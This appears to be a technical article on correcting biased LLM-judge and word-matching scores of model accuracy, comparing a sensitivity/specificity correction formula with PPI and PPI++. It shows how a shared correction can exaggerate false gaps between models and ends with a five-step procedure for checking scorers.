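Once a scorer's sensitivity and specificity are known, a formula from medical screening can correct the average score. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to LLM judges, but it works for any scorer that gives right-or-wrong marks. The accepted answers consist of correct answers that the scorer recognised and wrong answers that it let through:

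observed rate = sensitivity × true accuracy + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true accuracy).

Solving for the true accuracy gives

true accuracy = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Suppose a word-matching scorer accepts 40% of a model's answers. It accepts 60% of correct answers (a sensitivity of 0.60) and rejects 98% of wrong ones (a specificity of 0.98). The model's true accuracy is then (0.40 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.60 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.38 / 0.58, or about 0.66. As a check, if 66 of 100 answers were correct, the scorer would accept about 39.6 of those and 0.7 of the 34 wrong ones, for a total of about 40.

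The raw score can also be too high. Lee and colleagues give the example of a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, which overstates a model's accuracy when the true value is below 75% and understates it when the true value is above 75%. Without correction, such a judge would make weak and strong models look more alike than they are.

The formula corrects only the average. It doesn't identify which rejected answers were correct, so it can't repair the labels behind a detector's AUROC.

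### How many answers to grade by hand

Sensitivity and specificity come from a sample of answers that people have graded. Both are estimates, and their uncertainty has to go into the final interval. Write *p* for the observed rate on *n* answers, *θ* for the corrected accuracy, *q₁* for sensitivity measured on *m₁* correct answers, and *q₀* for specificity measured on *m₀* wrong ones. The variance of the corrected accuracy is then approximately

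[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ²q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)².

In the example, suppose the scorer has marked 1,000 answers and people have graded a separate random sample of 200, finding 131 correct and 69 wrong. The raw score's 95% interval is narrow, from 0.37 to 0.43, but far from the true value. The corrected interval runs from about 0.55 to 0.77. About three quarters of the corrected score's variance comes from uncertainty about sensitivity.

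Lee and colleagues add a small adjustment for small samples. They also suggest starting with ten correct and ten wrong answers, then grading more of whichever kind adds more uncertainty. In one of their examples, about 200 graded answers give an interval less than 10 points wide, but the rates in that example imply a true accuracy of zero, where the interval is cut off on one side. The word-matching example would need about 750 graded answers for an interval that narrow, even if the scorer had marked an unlimited number.

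Grading 350 random answers by hand, without the scorer, would give an equally narrow interval. The formula can therefore waste human grades when the scorer is poor. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, the formula gives a narrower interval than human grading alone only when both are above about 85%. Just above that threshold, it helps only for models that answer about half the questions correctly. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on human preferences from Chatbot Arena, and none was accurate enough for the formula to help, though GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

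*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares the formula with prediction-powered inference (PPI), which makes better use of the same grades. PPI subtracts the scorer's average from the human average in the graded sample, then adds the difference to the score on all the other answers. In the example, people accept 131 of the 200 answers and the scorer accepts 80, so PPI adds 25.5 points to the observed 40%. A refined version, PPI++, gives the scorer less weight when it predicts the human grades poorly.

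The published variance formulas give these 95% margins for the example, and for a better scorer with a sensitivity of 0.95:

| Method | Sensitivity 0.60 | Sensitivity 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 200 human grades alone | ±6.6 points | ±6.6 points |
| Correction formula | ±11.0 points | ±4.3 points |
| PPI | ±7.0 points | ±4.1 points |
| PPI++ | ±5.7 points | ±3.6 points |

PPI++ does best in both cases, and Chen and colleagues prove that for right-or-wrong marks no method can do better in large samples. But PPI and PPI++ need a graded sample that is representative of the answers being scored. The formula still works if the graded sample has a different share of correct answers, as long as the scorer's two error rates are the same in both sets. This makes it useful for reusing old human grades, including grades of another model's answers.

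### Two models, one correction

Reusing grades from another model fails when the scorer's errors depend on writing style. Suppose two models are both 80% accurate. The scorer accepts 95% of the terse model's correct answers and 60% of the verbose model's, and rejects 98% of both models' wrong answers. The measured accuracy is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.764 for the terse model and 0.8 × 0.60 + 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.484 for the verbose one.

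| Error rates used in the correction | Terse model | Verbose model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.76 | 0.48 | 0.28 |
| The terse model's, for both | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| The average of the two, for both | 0.99 | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| The verbose model's, for both | 1.28 | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| Each model's own | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.00 |

Correcting two scores with the same sensitivity and specificity widens the gap between them. When one corrected score is subtracted from the other, the specificity terms in the numerators cancel, which leaves the raw gap divided by sensitivity + specificity − 1. This divisor, Youden's J, is below 1 for any imperfect scorer. The correction therefore cannot shrink a false gap or reverse its direction.

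*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found the same problem in real data. Two judges graded the reasoning of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on MMLU-Pro questions. In biology, Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen. The table shows Gemma's estimated lead in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

| Method | Judge: Mistral Large | Judge: Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
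| No correction | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
| Formula, Qwen's error rates for both | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Formula, each model's own rates | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) |
| PPI++, each model's own grades | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | +13.7 (+4.2 to +22.4) |

Mistral Large accepted 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma's, so the raw scores put the wrong model ahead. The shared correction made this false lead at least about twice as large. Using separate rates removed the confident error but made the intervals too wide to be useful, because J was only 0.09 for Mistral Large's grading of Gemma.

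PPI++ put the correct model ahead but estimated a lead about three times too large. Doubling the number of graded answers hardly changed the estimates. All the PPI++ estimates used the same random split of the questions, so an unlucky split could explain the overestimate. In mathematics, where the models were within 0.3 points of each other, PPI++ was off by about one point, while the shared correction gave Qwen a lead of 5.7 or 8.9 points.

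These judges had a harder task than most answer scorers because they saw the question and the model's reasoning, but not the model's final choice or the reference answer. A judge with the reference would probably have a much higher J, so a shared correction would do less damage. Word matching doesn't have this advantage, because its sensitivity can differ between models as much as in the invented example.

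Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model, and treats a clear difference between models as a warning against using a shared correction. A shared correction can mislead even without a clear difference. In mathematics, the intervals for the difference in J included zero under both judges, but the shared correction still produced a false lead.

It is also safer to compare sensitivity and specificity separately than to compare J alone, because differences in the two can cancel out in J. On engineering questions, Mistral Large's sensitivity was 5.5 points higher for Gemma than for Qwen, while its specificity was 15.9 points lower. The difference in J was not clearly distinguishable from zero, yet the shared correction turned a true lead of 1.2 points into one of 20.8.

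Lee and colleagues suggest measuring the scorer's error rates separately for short and long answers and correcting each group before combining them. If length is the main reason the scorer treats two models differently, the same rates could be used for both models within each group, which would save some of the extra grading.

Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, instead adjust a judge's scores on one system and then test the adjustment on a small graded sample from every other system. If the average error is close to zero, they reuse the adjustment. Otherwise they make a new one or decline to report an accuracy. In a trial with five systems, the test correctly flagged one designed to be unhelpful, whose adjusted scores were off by 0.31 on average. But GPT-5 supplied the trusted grades, so the trial doesn't show how well the method matches human judgment.

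### A checking procedure

1. **Define which differences count as errors.** Before looking at any answers, the evaluator lists the changes that a scorer must accept, those it must reject and those that depend on the task. Xin puts boxed answers and units in the last group, and publishes the list so that others can dispute it. The evaluator then runs the two kinds of rewrite test. For rule-based scorers this needs no graders and no graphics processors, and Xin's 307,420 verdicts took five ordinary computing nodes. For an LLM judge, a small test takes about 80 calls.

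2. **Sample disagreements between scorers.** The evaluator marks all answers with two different scorers, such as a rule and a judge, and reads some of those on which they differ. This quickly reveals the causes of errors, but it can't supply error rates, because disagreements are not a random sample. It also misses mistakes that both scorers make. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies, cite a finding that the errors of nine leading judges overlapped so much that the nine were worth about two independent votes. A second scorer can be cheap if it sees only the answers that the first one rejects. In one training system in the review, this added 6% to the time per step.

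3. **Grade a random sample by hand for each model.** The sample has to include accepted answers as well as rejected ones, and graders shouldn't know which model wrote an answer or how the scorer marked it. Grading only one model's answers would favour that model, as it would have done on CORE-Bench. A comparison of two models needs twice as many grades as a shared correction. At a little over a minute per answer, the pace of Chandak and colleagues' graders, 200 answers take more than three hours per model. In Landesberg and Narayan's trial, one trusted grade cost as much as 16 judge scores, and human experts would probably cost more. The evaluator can then apply PPI++, or the formula if both error rates are low.

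4. **Report a range from several scorers.** The report gives each scorer's raw result next to the corrected estimate and its interval. If two models change places within the range, only the hand-graded comparison can support a claim about which is better. The scorers should have different weaknesses, because similar ones can agree on the same wrong result. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), which compares eight judges from two model families, therefore measures how strongly their errors are correlated as well as how accurate they are. The cost is one more marking run per scorer, which is close to nothing for word matching.

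5. **Publish the prompts and normalisation rules.** Two settings of Math-Verify disagreed on 49.9% of Xin's rewrites, so the name of a scorer is not enough to reproduce a result. Xin recommends reporting the version, the extraction settings and the software it runs on, and Fiedler adds the error rates for each model and whether the models shared a correction. Publishing these details costs very little. If the evaluator also releases the answers and their marks, other researchers can apply a different scorer without running the models again.
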